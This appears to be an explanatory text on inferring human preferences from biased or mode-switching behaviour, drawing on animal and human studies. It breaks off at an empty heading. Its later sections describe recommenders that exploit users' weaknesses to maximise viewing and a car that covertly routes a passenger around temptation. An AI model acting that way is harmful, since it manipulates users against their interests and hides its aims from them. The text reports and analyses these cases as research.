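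Hong and colleagues think many natural biases satisfy this condition, but they found a simple exception on a three-by-three grid, where going up is best if the reward is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. Temptation can produce the same pattern. Beth's detour around the doughnut shop made sense only if she valued the café moderately. If she valued it very little or very highly, she would take the direct street.

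The limit is tighter when c is larger. For a noisily rational choice between two options with β at 1, the curvature is p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of picking one of them. If the options never differ in value by more than 2, c is about 0.1 and the limit is 19 times the model error. If they can differ by as much as 5, the limit is about 300 times the model error. So the guarantee is weakest for people with strong preferences, whose choices hardly vary.

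The experiments gave better results than these multipliers suggest. On three small maps, simulated people walked towards a goal of unknown value, past lava and a smaller reward. Some underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, and others were short-sighted. The AI allowed for neither bias, but its error about the goal's value grew at most in proportion to the model error. Hong and colleagues found the same relationship in Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The simulated players misjudged their engines or were still learning, and the AI had to infer where the pad was.

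Ten real people also played the game. They tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the group, then gradually changed the AI's assumed model from a near-perfect player into this imitation. As the model improved, the AI inferred the pad's location more accurately, with no sudden failures. This supports the encouraging theorem, but the test was easy in some respects. The reward had only one unknown number, and combining ten people into one imitation averaged away most of the differences between them, including any changes of mode.

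### A rare mode barely counts

The limit in the second theorem uses an average over the situations the person actually visited. Suppose the food assistant assumes noisy rationality, with β at 1 and one set of values for all hours. The person again orders the doughnut 10% of the time at lunch and 70% at midnight. If the lunch orders reflect what they want, the assistant's results depend on which orders it has seen:

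| Midnight share of observed orders | Average model error | Error in the inferred preference | Forecast of doughnuts at midnight (true rate 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.52 | 1.79 | 40% |
| 100% | 1.03 | 3.04 | 70% |

In the top row, the average model error is tiny because midnight rarely comes up. The inferred preference is nearly right, as the theorem implies, but the midnight forecast is 59 points too low. In the bottom row, the forecast is perfect but the preference is badly wrong. So if the assistant has mostly seen the right mode, a small average error is evidence that it has the person's values nearly right, but not that it can predict what they will do in the other mode. If the person starts working night shifts, the average model error in the top row can rise a hundredfold without any change in either mode.

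Switching can also break the condition that the theorem relies on. Suppose a person choosing between two options is noisily rational with β at 1, except that they choose at random 2% of the time, which is not an unusual rate of lapses. They still pick an option at least 1% of the time however bad it becomes, so the curve of its log probability flattens out instead of continuing to bend downwards. The condition fails once the option is worse than the alternative by about 2.3.

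If the condition fails, the AI's inferences may still be good, but they aren't guaranteed to be. In the Lunar Lander test, the partly corrected models also mixed two ways of playing, but the inferred location still improved. However, the AI may not know whether the condition holds, and Hong and colleagues warn that relying on their limit when it doesn't could lead to catastrophically bad inferences that nobody notices.

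### Which errors a new situation amplifies

Hong and colleagues point out that a new environment can amplify a small difference between the inferred values and the true ones. For this reason, they bound the error in the inferred values but not how badly an AI might act on those values in another environment.

Suppose every healthy meal on the lunch menu is cheap and every unhealthy one is expensive. The person values health at 1 and cheapness at 1, but the assistant concludes that they value health at 2 and don't care about price. Its predictions at lunch are perfect, since the healthy meal is better by 2 under both sets of values. On a new menu where the healthy meals are expensive and the unhealthy ones are cheap, the person is indifferent, but the assistant is still sure that the healthy meal is better by 2.

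Optimization makes these errors worse, because an AI that looks for the highest inferred reward will tend to find options it has overrated. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) divides a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. If the two are correlated in the training data but not in deployment, optimizing the reward can favour options that score well only on the spurious part. In a simple case from the paper, training on a reward that predicted people's judgements well reduces the share of outputs they find acceptable.

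Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues about inferring values. They argue that squared distance is a poor measure of how much two reward functions differ, because two functions can be very close and still rank every plan in opposite orders. They compare the rankings instead, and prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about the person's discount rate, or about how actions lead to outcomes, can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one by that measure.

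Suppose the AI assumes that a day's delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99. Receiving 1,000 today and losing 1,010.10 tomorrow then cancel out, so the AI expects the pair to have no effect on behaviour. If the person's real rate is 0.98, the pair is worth about 10 to them and does affect what they do, and the AI has to explain that effect by some other reward. Because the theorem allows the pair to be as large as necessary, even the slightest mistake about the rate can outweigh everything else the person wants.

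Hong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the discount rate, that a small mistake in it causes at most a proportionally small error. They assume log-concavity and that only one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate reply that the second assumption fails in most real cases. But Skalse and Abate's own result covers every conceivable reward function, including ones with enormous gains and losses that cancel out. Ordinary preferences, such as a taste in lunch, don't look like that. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such functions may avoid some of the problem, if the AI can do so without ruling out the true one.

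They also note that a wrong β does no harm by their measure, because it changes the scale of the inferred values but not their ranking. This assumes that the AI knows the person's behaviour completely. A wrong β did matter in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, where the AI had only five pieces of feedback.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) responds to this brittleness by using no explicit model of the person. It trains a system on tasks with known rewards to infer rewards directly from behaviour. Outside the laboratory, this method faces the same difficulty as calibrating β, particularly for people who are tempted.

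Another approach is to choose which situations to learn from. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a new environment amplifies errors in the parts of the reward function that matter there but that earlier demonstrations hardly tested. In the lunch example, that part is the balance between health and price. Their method first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn, then in whichever would reveal most about the parts still in doubt. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn rewards that carried over equally well.

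An assistant could do something similar by offering a few menus on which the healthy meal costs more. The guarantee assumes that people are noisily rational with a known β in every environment. If they aren't, Villin and colleagues add an error to the guarantee, proportional to how far the person's choices fall short of the best ones. Carefully chosen menus would therefore settle whether the person cares about price, but if the only way to test a midnight menu is to watch the person order from it at midnight, the extra orders will also reflect the temptation.

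## Detecting when a person switches to another mode

An assistant can have correct rules for what someone orders when deliberating and when tempted, and still forecast badly because it can't tell which rule applies today. It has to infer the mode from the orders and whatever else it can observe. Neuroscientists face the same problem with laboratory animals, and most of the evidence on switching comes from mice and rats rather than people.

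### The hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model treats a sequence of choices as the product of modes that nobody observes directly. It has three parts:

- the probability that the person starts in each mode;
- a choice rule for each mode;
- the probability of moving from each mode to each other mode between one choice and the next.

"Markov" means that the next mode depends only on the current one, and not on how long the person has been in it.

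In the food assistant example, as before, the person has a 10% chance of ordering a doughnut when deliberating and a 70% chance when tempted. Suppose that between orders, a deliberating person has a 5% chance of becoming tempted, and a tempted person has a 10% chance of returning to deliberation. Each period of deliberation then lasts 20 orders on average, and each period of temptation lasts 10. The person is tempted a third of the time, and 30% of their orders are doughnuts.

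Someone with no modes, who has a 30% chance of picking the doughnut every time, has the same average but a different pattern of choices. The person with modes picks a doughnut 53% of the time after a doughnut, but only 20% of the time after a healthy meal. For the person without modes, both figures are 30%. Habit can also produce runs of the same choice, so researchers often include the previous choice in each mode's rule.

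The rule for choosing in each mode can be very simple. *Pupil size predicts exploration through critical slowing in prefrontal dynamics* models an exploring animal as picking every option equally often, and an exploiting animal as always picking its current favourite. Other models use the logistic formula from noisy rationality, with different weights in each mode.

In practice, the assistant has to estimate these percentages without observing the modes. The usual method, expectation–maximization, starts with a guess for each percentage. It calculates how probable each mode was at each order, uses those probabilities as weights to re-estimate the percentages, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Different starting guesses can lead to different final estimates, so researchers run the method several times and keep the best fit.

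Researchers also have to decide how many modes to allow, usually by checking how well each version of the model predicts choices that weren't used to fit it. Then they have to name the modes. The method may find a rule under which a person often chooses doughnuts, but calling that mode "tempted" is the researchers' interpretation.

### Three doughnuts in a row

Suppose the assistant knows that the person was deliberating when they last ordered, and that there is a 5% chance they are tempted at the next order. They then order a doughnut, which has a probability of 70% if they are tempted and 10% if they are deliberating. Multiplying each mode's probability by its chance of a doughnut gives 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 for temptation and 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for deliberation. The probability that they are tempted is therefore 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.095), or 27%.

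The person may switch again before the second order, so the assistant first adjusts its probability to 0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.05 = 0.28. Then it repeats the calculation.

| Order | Probability of the tempted mode before the order | After a doughnut |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 27% |
| Second | 28% | 73% |
| Third | 67% | 93% |

After one doughnut, the assistant should still think the person is probably deliberating, because deliberating people sometimes order doughnuts and switches are uncommon. Detecting a switch often takes longer than the table suggests, since a tempted person orders a healthy meal 30% of the time. If the person has just become tempted and stays that way, the assistant's probability that they are tempted passes 50% by the second order in only 49% of cases, and by the third in 78%.

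The assistant is also slow to detect when the temptation ends. If the fourth order is a healthy meal, it still estimates a 64% chance that the person is tempted. A second healthy meal lowers this to 33%.

An assistant can detect a switch much better in hindsight. After it has seen all three doughnuts, its estimate of the probability that the person was already tempted at the first rises from 27% to 81%. Researchers who analyse recorded behaviour usually judge each moment by the choices made before and after it, so their results overstate how confident an assistant could have been at the time.

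### Switching in mice and rats

Animals that have learned a task well still make mistakes when the right answer is obvious. Psychologists call these mistakes lapses, and in rodent experiments they can make up 10–20% of trials. The standard model treats lapses as independent, as if the animal tossed a biased coin before each choice to decide whether to pay attention.

Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested this with 37 trained mice in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, sometimes very faintly, and the mouse turned a wheel to show which side the pattern was on. A correct answer earned water. The researchers chose a model with three modes. In the "engaged" mode the mouse relied heavily on the pattern, and in the other two it was biased towards the left or the right whatever the screen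 showed. One mouse was correct 80% of the time overall, but 90% when engaged and about 60% when biased.

A typical mouse stayed engaged for 24 trials at a time and biased for 12 or 13, whereas the coin-tossing model with a 20% lapse rate implies lapses that last 1.25 trials on average. Mice switched modes at least once in 83% of the 2,017 sessions, each of which was 90 trials long. Ashwood and colleagues also showed that a model with lasting modes and one with independent lapses can produce identical curves of average accuracy against the strength of the pattern. An AI that kept only averages therefore could not tell the two models apart.

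The switches also seem to have been abrupt. A model in which the mouse's strategy drifts gradually predicted held-out choices less well than the switching model for all 37 mice. The number of modes is less certain. The researchers preferred a model with three because it was easier to interpret, but models with four or five predicted slightly better. They also had at least 3,000 trials from each mouse, and someone who orders one meal a day would take more than eight years to provide that many choices.

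Later experiments looked for what drives the switches. Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow (2025), in *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, let the switching probabilities depend on recent events:

probability of moving from mode i to mode j ∝ exp(B_ij + w_j · x)

B_ij is a baseline for that pair of modes, x contains recent choices, patterns and rewards, and w_j is how strongly each one pushes the animal toward mode j. In 37 mice, a run of rewards made disengagement more likely, perhaps because the mice were no longer thirsty. Recent choices and patterns predicted whether a mouse would lean left or right.

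Leaning towards one side sometimes helped the mice in this experiment. After the first 90 trials, the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time for a stretch, then on the other, and the mice tended to lean towards the more likely side, so they did well even when disengaged. A mode that looks like inattention can therefore be a reasonable response to the situation, and an AI that treated it as a lapse would misinterpret the mouse's behavior.

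Knowing the recent events raised the typical probability that the model gave to each choice by only about 1%. This adds up to strong evidence over hundreds of trials but hardly helps predict the next one.

Arousal was a better guide. Hulsey, Zumwalt and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, filmed 13 mice as they sorted sounds or images. The mice were most likely to be in their best mode when their pupils were an intermediate size, and most likely to be disengaged when their pupils were very small or very wide. A program given only pupil size and movement could distinguish the best mode from disengagement with 88% accuracy, and from other poor modes with 78%. The researchers took these measurements just before each sound or image appeared, and therefore before the mouse chose. The best pupil size varied between mice and was smaller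 for sounds than for images, so a detector would need to be calibrated separately for each individual and probably for each task.

Modes can also vary with the time of day. In *Diurnal rhythms of choice*, Senne, Xia and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 560,000 trials from 18 rats that could do a task at any hour in the boxes where they lived. The rats had to judge which of two lights was flashing more often. Their most accurate mode was most common in the dark, when rats are normally active, and their less accurate modes were most common around feeding and early in the light period. In one rat that the researchers describe in detail, the accurate mode was slow and "patient" while the others were faster and more "impulsive". Part of this daily pattern may be due to lighting. When six rats did the task at a fixed hour, their accuracy changed with whether the room lights were on or off,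 perhaps because the flashes were easier to see in the dark.

A change of circumstances can alter how often each mode occurs without creating new modes. Delgado-Sallent, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Psychedelics shift decision strategies and reconfigure orbitofrontal dynamics*, gave mice psilocybin or ketamine before a similar task. The same three modes described their choices with and without the drugs, but the drugged mice spent more time in the mode that relied on the lights. An AI that already knew the modes could have kept them and re-estimated only their frequencies, which is encouraging for extrapolation. It would still have made some errors, because the drugs also made the mice more cautious within each mode.

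### Switching in people

Ashwood and colleagues also applied their model to 27 people who judged which of two clouds of moving dots was more orderly. For 24 of them, a model with two or three lasting modes beat the model with independent lapses, and the typical session included six switches. But these modes were much more alike than those of the mice. In the two-mode model, people paid attention in both modes, but leaned slightly towards one answer in the first and the other answer in the second. This model typically assigned each choice a probability only about 1% higher than the model with independent lapses did, while the gain for the mouse described above was 6%.

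People may switch modes more sharply under time pressure. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) reanalyses an experiment by Dutilh, Wagenmakers and colleagues on the view that people told to hurry alternate between fast guessing and slower, more accurate answers, and cannot trade accuracy for speed gradually.

If guesses are fast, response times should help to reveal them. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* tested this on 184 people, 153 of whom had depression. Participants judged whether a cartoon face had a short or long mouth, and were rewarded more often for correctly identifying one of the two. They were right about 80% of the time in the engaged mode and about half the time in the lapsed mode. The second figure partly follows from the model's definition of lapsing as guessing. Lapsed answers were also much faster, which the model did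 not require. In simulations where the true mode was known, choices alone identified it about 80% of the time, and adding response times improved accuracy.

The length of lapses is far less clear. In that analysis, people who had lapsed had a 21% chance of being engaged again on the next trial if they didn't have depression and an 11% chance if they did, which implies lapses of about five and nine trials respectively. *Shared hidden-factor information framework for multiple behavioral tasks* covers the same experiment and almost the same people, but combines it with a second task about the direction of arrows. For the faces, it puts those chances at 99.9% and 59%, which implies lapses of only one or two trials.

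The first analysis had given reason to expect this, since its range of uncertainty for people without depression ran from below 1% to 99%. These people left the engaged mode on fewer than 1% of trials, so there were few lapses to learn from. An assistant would have the same trouble with any rare mode. The length of a lapse matters a good deal, because an assistant would have time to notice and respond to a lapse of nine trials but not to a lapse of one.

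In the study closest to the food assistant case, *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice*, March and Gluth (2025) had 70 people choose between pairs of foods, once when hungry and once after a protein shake. Each food appeared as a photograph with a nutritional score beside it. Hungry people gave more weight to taste relative to health and chose the tastier food more often, though only by about five percentage points, judging from the model's coefficients. They also spent more of their time looking at the photographs and less looking at the scores, which accounted for part of the change in their choices.

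Hunger had no detectable effect on how long participants took to choose, so an assistant that had learned to spot guessing by its speed would miss hunger. Eye movements did differ with hunger, but only slightly, so a few glances at a menu would be weak evidence of whether a particular person was hungry. March and Gluth also controlled each person's hunger and compared two sessions, so their results show that choices differ between states, but not how suddenly people switch between them.

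Bodily signals can also mark a change in a person's beliefs rather than a change of mode. Li, Marble and colleagues (2026), in *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, asked about 60 people to predict and then reproduce colours in a sequence that occasionally jumped. Their pupils widened between 1.5 and 4 seconds after a colour that suggested a jump, and an early electrical response in the brain grew larger. People with stronger signals also adjusted their expectations more appropriately. The hidden change was in the colour sequence, and the signals marked people revising their beliefs about it. An assistant with a camera might mistake wide pupils for a sign of temptation when the person had only noticed that their usual restaurant was closed.

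### What people can report about themselves

The assistant could ask the person what they expect to order tonight, but people predict their own choices worst when they will be in a different emotional or bodily state. In a "cold" state, without hunger, fear or craving, they underestimate how much a "hot" state will change what they want. The economist George Loewenstein calls this the hot–cold empathy gap.

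*fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* sums up several experiments. Smokers who were not craving a cigarette underestimated how much they would value one during a craving. Researchers have found similar gaps for thirst, for embarrassing public performances such as miming, and among people addicted to heroin. If the person in the food example makes the same mistake at noon, they will say they are unlikely to want a doughnut at midnight. An assistant that used this answer as its forecast would underestimate how likely they are to want one in their midnight mode.

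People in a hot state may also make the opposite error and assume that it will last. Kramer and colleagues reported that thirst influenced what adults thought they would want in the future, as it does with children. However, that evidence was weak. *“These pretzels are making me thirsty” so I’ll have water tomorrow*, a replication attempt, notes that the original two studies had only 33 and 32 adults and did not randomly assign them to conditions. The thirsty group answered in a laboratory and the comparison group in a lecture.

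A hot state doesn't always make decisions worse. In *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach*, people played a card game in which they had to learn which decks paid off, and those who had fasted overnight did better than those who had eaten. So the assistant could use a reliable report of hunger to choose which rule to use for its forecast, but even a reliable report wouldn't be evidence that the person's choices needed correcting.

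Asking people about the present works better than asking them about the future. *The Relative Accuracy of Different Methods for Measuring Mind Wandering Subtypes* includes a study by Zanesco and colleagues, who interrupted 537 members of the US military during a dull task and asked them to rate how focused they were, from 1 to 6. The researchers could distinguish hidden states of attention by fitting a Markov model to the ratings, and they found the same in two other datasets. Someone ordering food can probably answer a similar question, such as "How hungry are you?" It is less certain that people can tell when they are being tempted, and frequent questions might also change how they choose.

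### Judging each choice by its content

A hidden Markov model needs a sequence of choices from the same person. The comparisons that developers use to train chatbots often come from many people and in no useful order, so Horter and colleagues judge each one separately. They used questions that lead people into known errors, such as the Linda problem, in which people read about an outspoken woman who cares about discrimination. Many judge her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Each comparison paired the correct answer with the one a particular bias would produce.

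A language model acted as judge. It read the question, both answers and the recorded preference, and estimated the probability D that the preference reflected a bias. The researchers then set β for that comparison:

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to half, and k controls how sharply it falls. When D is well above θ, β is close to zero and the comparison has almost no influence on the reward model. The judge assesses the answer that the person chose instead of the difficulty of the question, so someone who sees through the Linda problem keeps their full influence.

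The researchers trained chatbots on these comparisons and measured how often they gave the correct answer to new questions:

| Biased labels for each sound one | Fixed β | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Without this training, the chatbot was right 42.4% of the time. When biased labels outnumbered sound ones three to one, the ordinary method made it much less accurate, while the judge's version made it more accurate. No fixed β helped, because the biased labels still outweighed the sound ones three to one. For training to favor the correct answer, β has to be more than three times as high for the sound labels as for the biased ones.

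The gains depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the chatbot's score rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four that the judge identified less than 55% of the time, which is close to guessing, the score rose by at most one point.

These were favourable conditions. Horter and colleagues simulated the biased labels by marking the biased answer as preferred in a set share of cases, and every question had a known right answer. They needed those answers to choose θ and k. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge was consistently backwards, so that they could reverse its verdict. A judge can see from the text that choosing the feminist bank teller is a mistake, but the text of a doughnut order doesn't show whether the order was a lapse. Horter and colleagues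 also acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people explicitly said risks paternalism, and they defend doing so only for biases that psychologists have documented over many years.

### Which switches an assistant can detect

A switch to another mode is harder to detect when such switches are rare. If the chance of becoming tempted in the doughnut calculation is 0.5% per order rather than 5%, three doughnuts in a row raise the probability of temptation to only 62%, instead of 93%. The assistant would also have seen few tempted orders from which to learn the 70%, much as the face experiment had few lapses.

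Short spells of temptation are even harder to detect. Suppose the chance of becoming tempted is again 5%, but a tempted person has a 90% chance of switching back before the next order. Then the probability that the person is tempted never rises above a third, however many doughnuts they order in a row. Each doughnut is evidence that they were tempted when they ordered it, but the temptation has nearly always passed by the next order.

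A mode that is missing from the model can go undetected for months. Suppose that under stress the person stops reading the menu and reorders their last meal, which happens to be healthy. The assistant models only deliberation and temptation, so after a run of healthy meals it becomes more than 97% sure that the person is deliberating. It could catch some new modes by watching for choices that are improbable under both modes it models, but it would be slow to catch this one, because a person who really was deliberating would order 20 healthy meals in a row 12% of the time.

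Evidence other than the choice itself helps most. Suppose the person places 60% of their tempted orders and 10% of their deliberate ones in less than ten seconds, whichever meal they pick. A quick doughnut order is 42 times as likely under temptation, and a single one raises the probability that the person is tempted from 5% to 69%, nearly as much as two doughnut orders did without the timing. The assistant must have learned these percentages from this person in this mode, since hunger had no detectable effect on response times in March and Gluth's study.

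The clock is a better sign in one respect, because the assistant can read it before the person chooses anything. If past orders show that the person is tempted on half of all midnights, the assistant starts with a 50% probability that the person is tempted, and raises it to 88% after they order one doughnut. It can make this calculation only because it has seen the person order at midnight before.

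## Acting for a person whose mode is uncertain

At midnight the person asks for a doughnut. From the hour and the request, the assistant is 88% sure that they are tempted, and it has to decide whether to place the order, ask a question or do something else. An assistant can use its knowledge of the temptation to help someone past a weak moment or to sell them more doughnuts, so that knowledge alone doesn't determine what it should do.

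### What a recommender does with a bias

Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong simulated this choice in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. A recommender picks one video a day for a user from 1,000 new ones, and scores a point if the user watches it to the end. Five features of each video, such as genre and storyline, matter to what people enjoy. Another five, such as cliffhangers, are tricks that keep them watching. Users differ in their tastes and in which tricks work on them, and the chance that a user finishes a video is

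exp(−(distance from the user's tastes)² − (distance from the user's weaknesses)²)

A well-aimed trick can therefore make up for a dull story. But the user benefits only when the video suits their tastes. Watching is worth 10 − 100 × (distance from tastes)² to them, and doing something else is worth 0.

In an invented example, a recommender that maximizes the chance of a user finishing a video chooses between a documentary and a serial full of cliffhangers. The documentary has a squared distance of 0.05 from the user's tastes and 0.80 from their weaknesses, so they finish it 43% of the time, and it is worth 5 to them. The serial has squared distances of 0.15 from their tastes and 0.10 from their weaknesses, so they finish it 78% of the time, but it is worth −5 to them. The recommender picks the serial.

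Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users:

| What the recommender knows at first | What it aims for | Videos finished | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes and weaknesses | Finished videos | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Only weaknesses | Finished videos | Fewer at first, then rising | Worst at first, then improving |
| Only tastes | Finished videos | Same as for weaknesses | Least bad at first, then declining |
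| Nothing | Finished videos | Under 40% at first, then rising | Negative |
| Tastes | The user's enjoyment | About 46% | About +3 |

A recommender that has data only on someone's tastes can raise its score only by offering them something they like, while one that has data only on their weaknesses can raise its score without giving them anything in return. Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, concludes that this difference holds for AIs at every level of power and alignment.

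The simulation supports a narrower claim, since the value to the user in the table becomes positive only when the recommender's aim changes. Ignorance of the user's weaknesses also doesn't last. Every recommender that aims for finished videos learns from what the user watches and drifts towards the first row of the table. Keeping biases out of its initial knowledge delays this. Gorman and Armstrong would rather have an AI learn values directly than infer them from behaviour with a model of people's biases, but that requires someone to supply the labels.

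### When more use means less benefit

A company with good intentions can do the same damage. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

In their model, the platform wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay. After each item, an impulsive system pulls the user on to the next one with probability p, which the researchers call "moreishness". When it doesn't, a forward-looking system decides whether to leave. That system is still interested after each item with probability q. While it is interested, an item is worth v on average, and every item costs W in time that the user could have spent elsewhere. This gives

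benefit to the user = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p × W / (1 − p)

items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula is the part of the visit the user wanted, and the second is the part where they couldn't stop. If the benefit would be negative, the forward-looking system keeps them off the platform altogether. With v at 2, W at 1 and q at 0.9 (invented values), the formulas give:

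| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user has quit) | 0 |

Visits are longest just before the user quits, at a p of about 0.91, when the user views 20 items and gets no benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when a platform changes only moreishness and maximizes time spent. The company would see time spent rise steadily until its heaviest users quit.

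Suppose the platform had instead left p at 0 and found content that raised q to 0.95. Visits would also last 20 items, but the benefit would be 20. The company can't distinguish these two cases by visit length alone, even if it runs an experiment comparing how long people stay on two versions of the site.

Some appeal to impulse is harmless or even beneficial. If moreish items are also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + 0.4p, the benefit peaks at 11 when p = 0.5. A sensible host refills the salad without asking but hesitates before refilling the chips. To make the same distinction, a platform needs evidence besides time spent, such as a few users' answers when asked afterwards whether the visit was worth it.

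Kleinberg and colleagues, like Peysakhovich, count the forward-looking system's benefit as the person's real benefit. That is hard to accept when the forward-looking system keeps the person from ever having fun.

### A route around the doughnut shop

The same kind of knowledge can help. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) adapts the streets from Evans and colleagues' study of temptation. A passenger who wants to eat healthily asks a self-driving car to take them to the nearest vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop. When the shop is close enough, the passenger takes the wheel, stops there and later regrets it. A car that predicts this can turn off earlier and take a route that is two steps longer but stays clear of the shop.

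At each step the car proposes a move, and the passenger either allows it or overrides it at some cost in effort. The passenger overrides when

value of their own best move − value of the car's move > effort of taking over

Both values come from the passenger's own hyperbolic discounting. Early in the trip, the detour therefore seems to them a slightly clumsy choice that isn't worth correcting, but near the shop, driving past seems a real loss.

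The car isn't told how steeply the passenger discounts the future or how much effort an override takes. In the simulations, it first tried the direct route. When the passenger took over at the doughnut shop, the car updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule and switched to the detour. This worked when the effort of taking over was moderate, from about 0.2 to 0.4 on the model's scale. When the effort was lower, the passenger overrode the detour too, and the car learned to drive to the shop. When it was higher, the passenger put up with being driven past the shop.

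One objection is that this is paternalism. The car chooses which of the passenger's conflicting wishes counts and guides them towards it without telling them, although behaviour alone can't show that it chose correctly.

Two features of the design answer part of the objection. The passenger asked for help with eating healthily, so the car is carrying out a request rather than imposing a diet. Çelikok and colleagues also require that the AI never take an option away, so the passenger can always take the wheel. The video recommender has neither feature.

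The second reply is weaker than it looks. In the simulations, the car does most for the passenger's health when overriding it is a nuisance. A designer who judged the car by its results would therefore have a reason to make overriding harder, which would leave the passenger little real freedom to override it. The passenger in this model also expects the car to agree with them from the next step onwards, so they never suspect what the detour is for. A car that said "I'm going round the doughnut shop, is that all right?" would give them a real choice, but it might also make them think of doughnuts.

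Explaining can also take a long time. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that collects rocks using a sensor. The machine has an accurate model of the sensor, which works well from a distance, but its human partner thinks the sensor is nearly useless and won't let the rover pick up a rock after only one reading. The machine could repeat the measurement until the human is convinced, but this may take longer than driving to every rock.

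The machine also learns less from overrides than it seems to. In another simulation, a person overestimated how often diagonal moves would fail. The machine identified this error within about ten steps and did better than the person would have done alone. When the researchers swapped the roles and gave the machine the wrong beliefs, it learned from the person's overrides to act much as the person did. HIIT's *Artificial intelligence can offset human frailties, leading to better decisions* describes this as the AI learning from the human when the human is right. But whether the person is right or wrong, an override shows the machine only what they won't allow. A passenger may take the wheel, for example, because they insist on a doughnut or because they have noticed a blocked road.

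### Advice that brings on a bias

The biases discussed so far have been the person's own, but an assistant can also cause one by the way it words its advice. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, tested this on 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Each participant answered about six questions from a set of 363 in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. After answering each question, they rated their confidence, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then change their answer. They then learned the correct answer and explained any change.

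Across 939 answers, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, so the analyses helped overall. But participants switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in an average of 2.81% of cases.

| Model | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on example answers (Tülu 3) | 15.1% | 6.6% |

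Some of these switches happened because the model was wrong. Among people who had started with the correct answer, 10.3% abandoned it after reading an analysis that reached the wrong one. But 5.6% abandoned it even when the model's answer was correct. One participant had rightly judged that a patient with earwax and good hearing needed no treatment, but changed their answer after reading in the analysis that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as loss aversion. Another participant focused on a single phrase about cell growth, which fits anchoring. The most common pattern, found in 58.9% of the explanations the researchers coded, was deference to the AI as an expert.

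These explanations are weak evidence about causes. Participants wrote them after learning the right answer, when they had a reason to make excuses. Everyone also read an analysis before revising, so some of the harmful switches may have been ordinary second thoughts.

To isolate the effect of wording, Cheng and colleagues held the medical facts fixed and had each model present them. A language model then played two readers, one told to reason like a Bayesian and one told to show human biases. The two readers disagreed on about 1% of questions when GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the text, and on 15% when Llama 3.1 8B did. Wording therefore seems to matter less with stronger models. But when the models also chose which facts to include, disagreement rose to about 10% for GPT-5.1. The readers were simulated, and language models are unreliable guides to human error, so the rates for real doctors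 could be quite different.

Even neutral advice can make decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses people who treat an AI's advice as independent evidence when it rests partly on information they already have. Suppose a doctor treats a patient only if the probability of disease is above 50%. She starts at 1 in 7, and a test result multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the probability to 40%. An AI that has read the same test result tells her that it points to the disease. If she counts this as a second piece of evidence, she multiplies the odds by 4 again, reaches 73% and treats.

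Amin and colleagues show that advice improves a decision only if the benefit of its new information outweighs the harm from errors people make in using it. When what the person knows and what the AI knows overlap moderately, advice helps only if the AI is good enough. When the overlap is large, advice never helps, and the better decision comes from the person or the AI alone. This result is theoretical, but it gives an assistant a reason to withhold some true opinions.

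### Chatbot users in crisis

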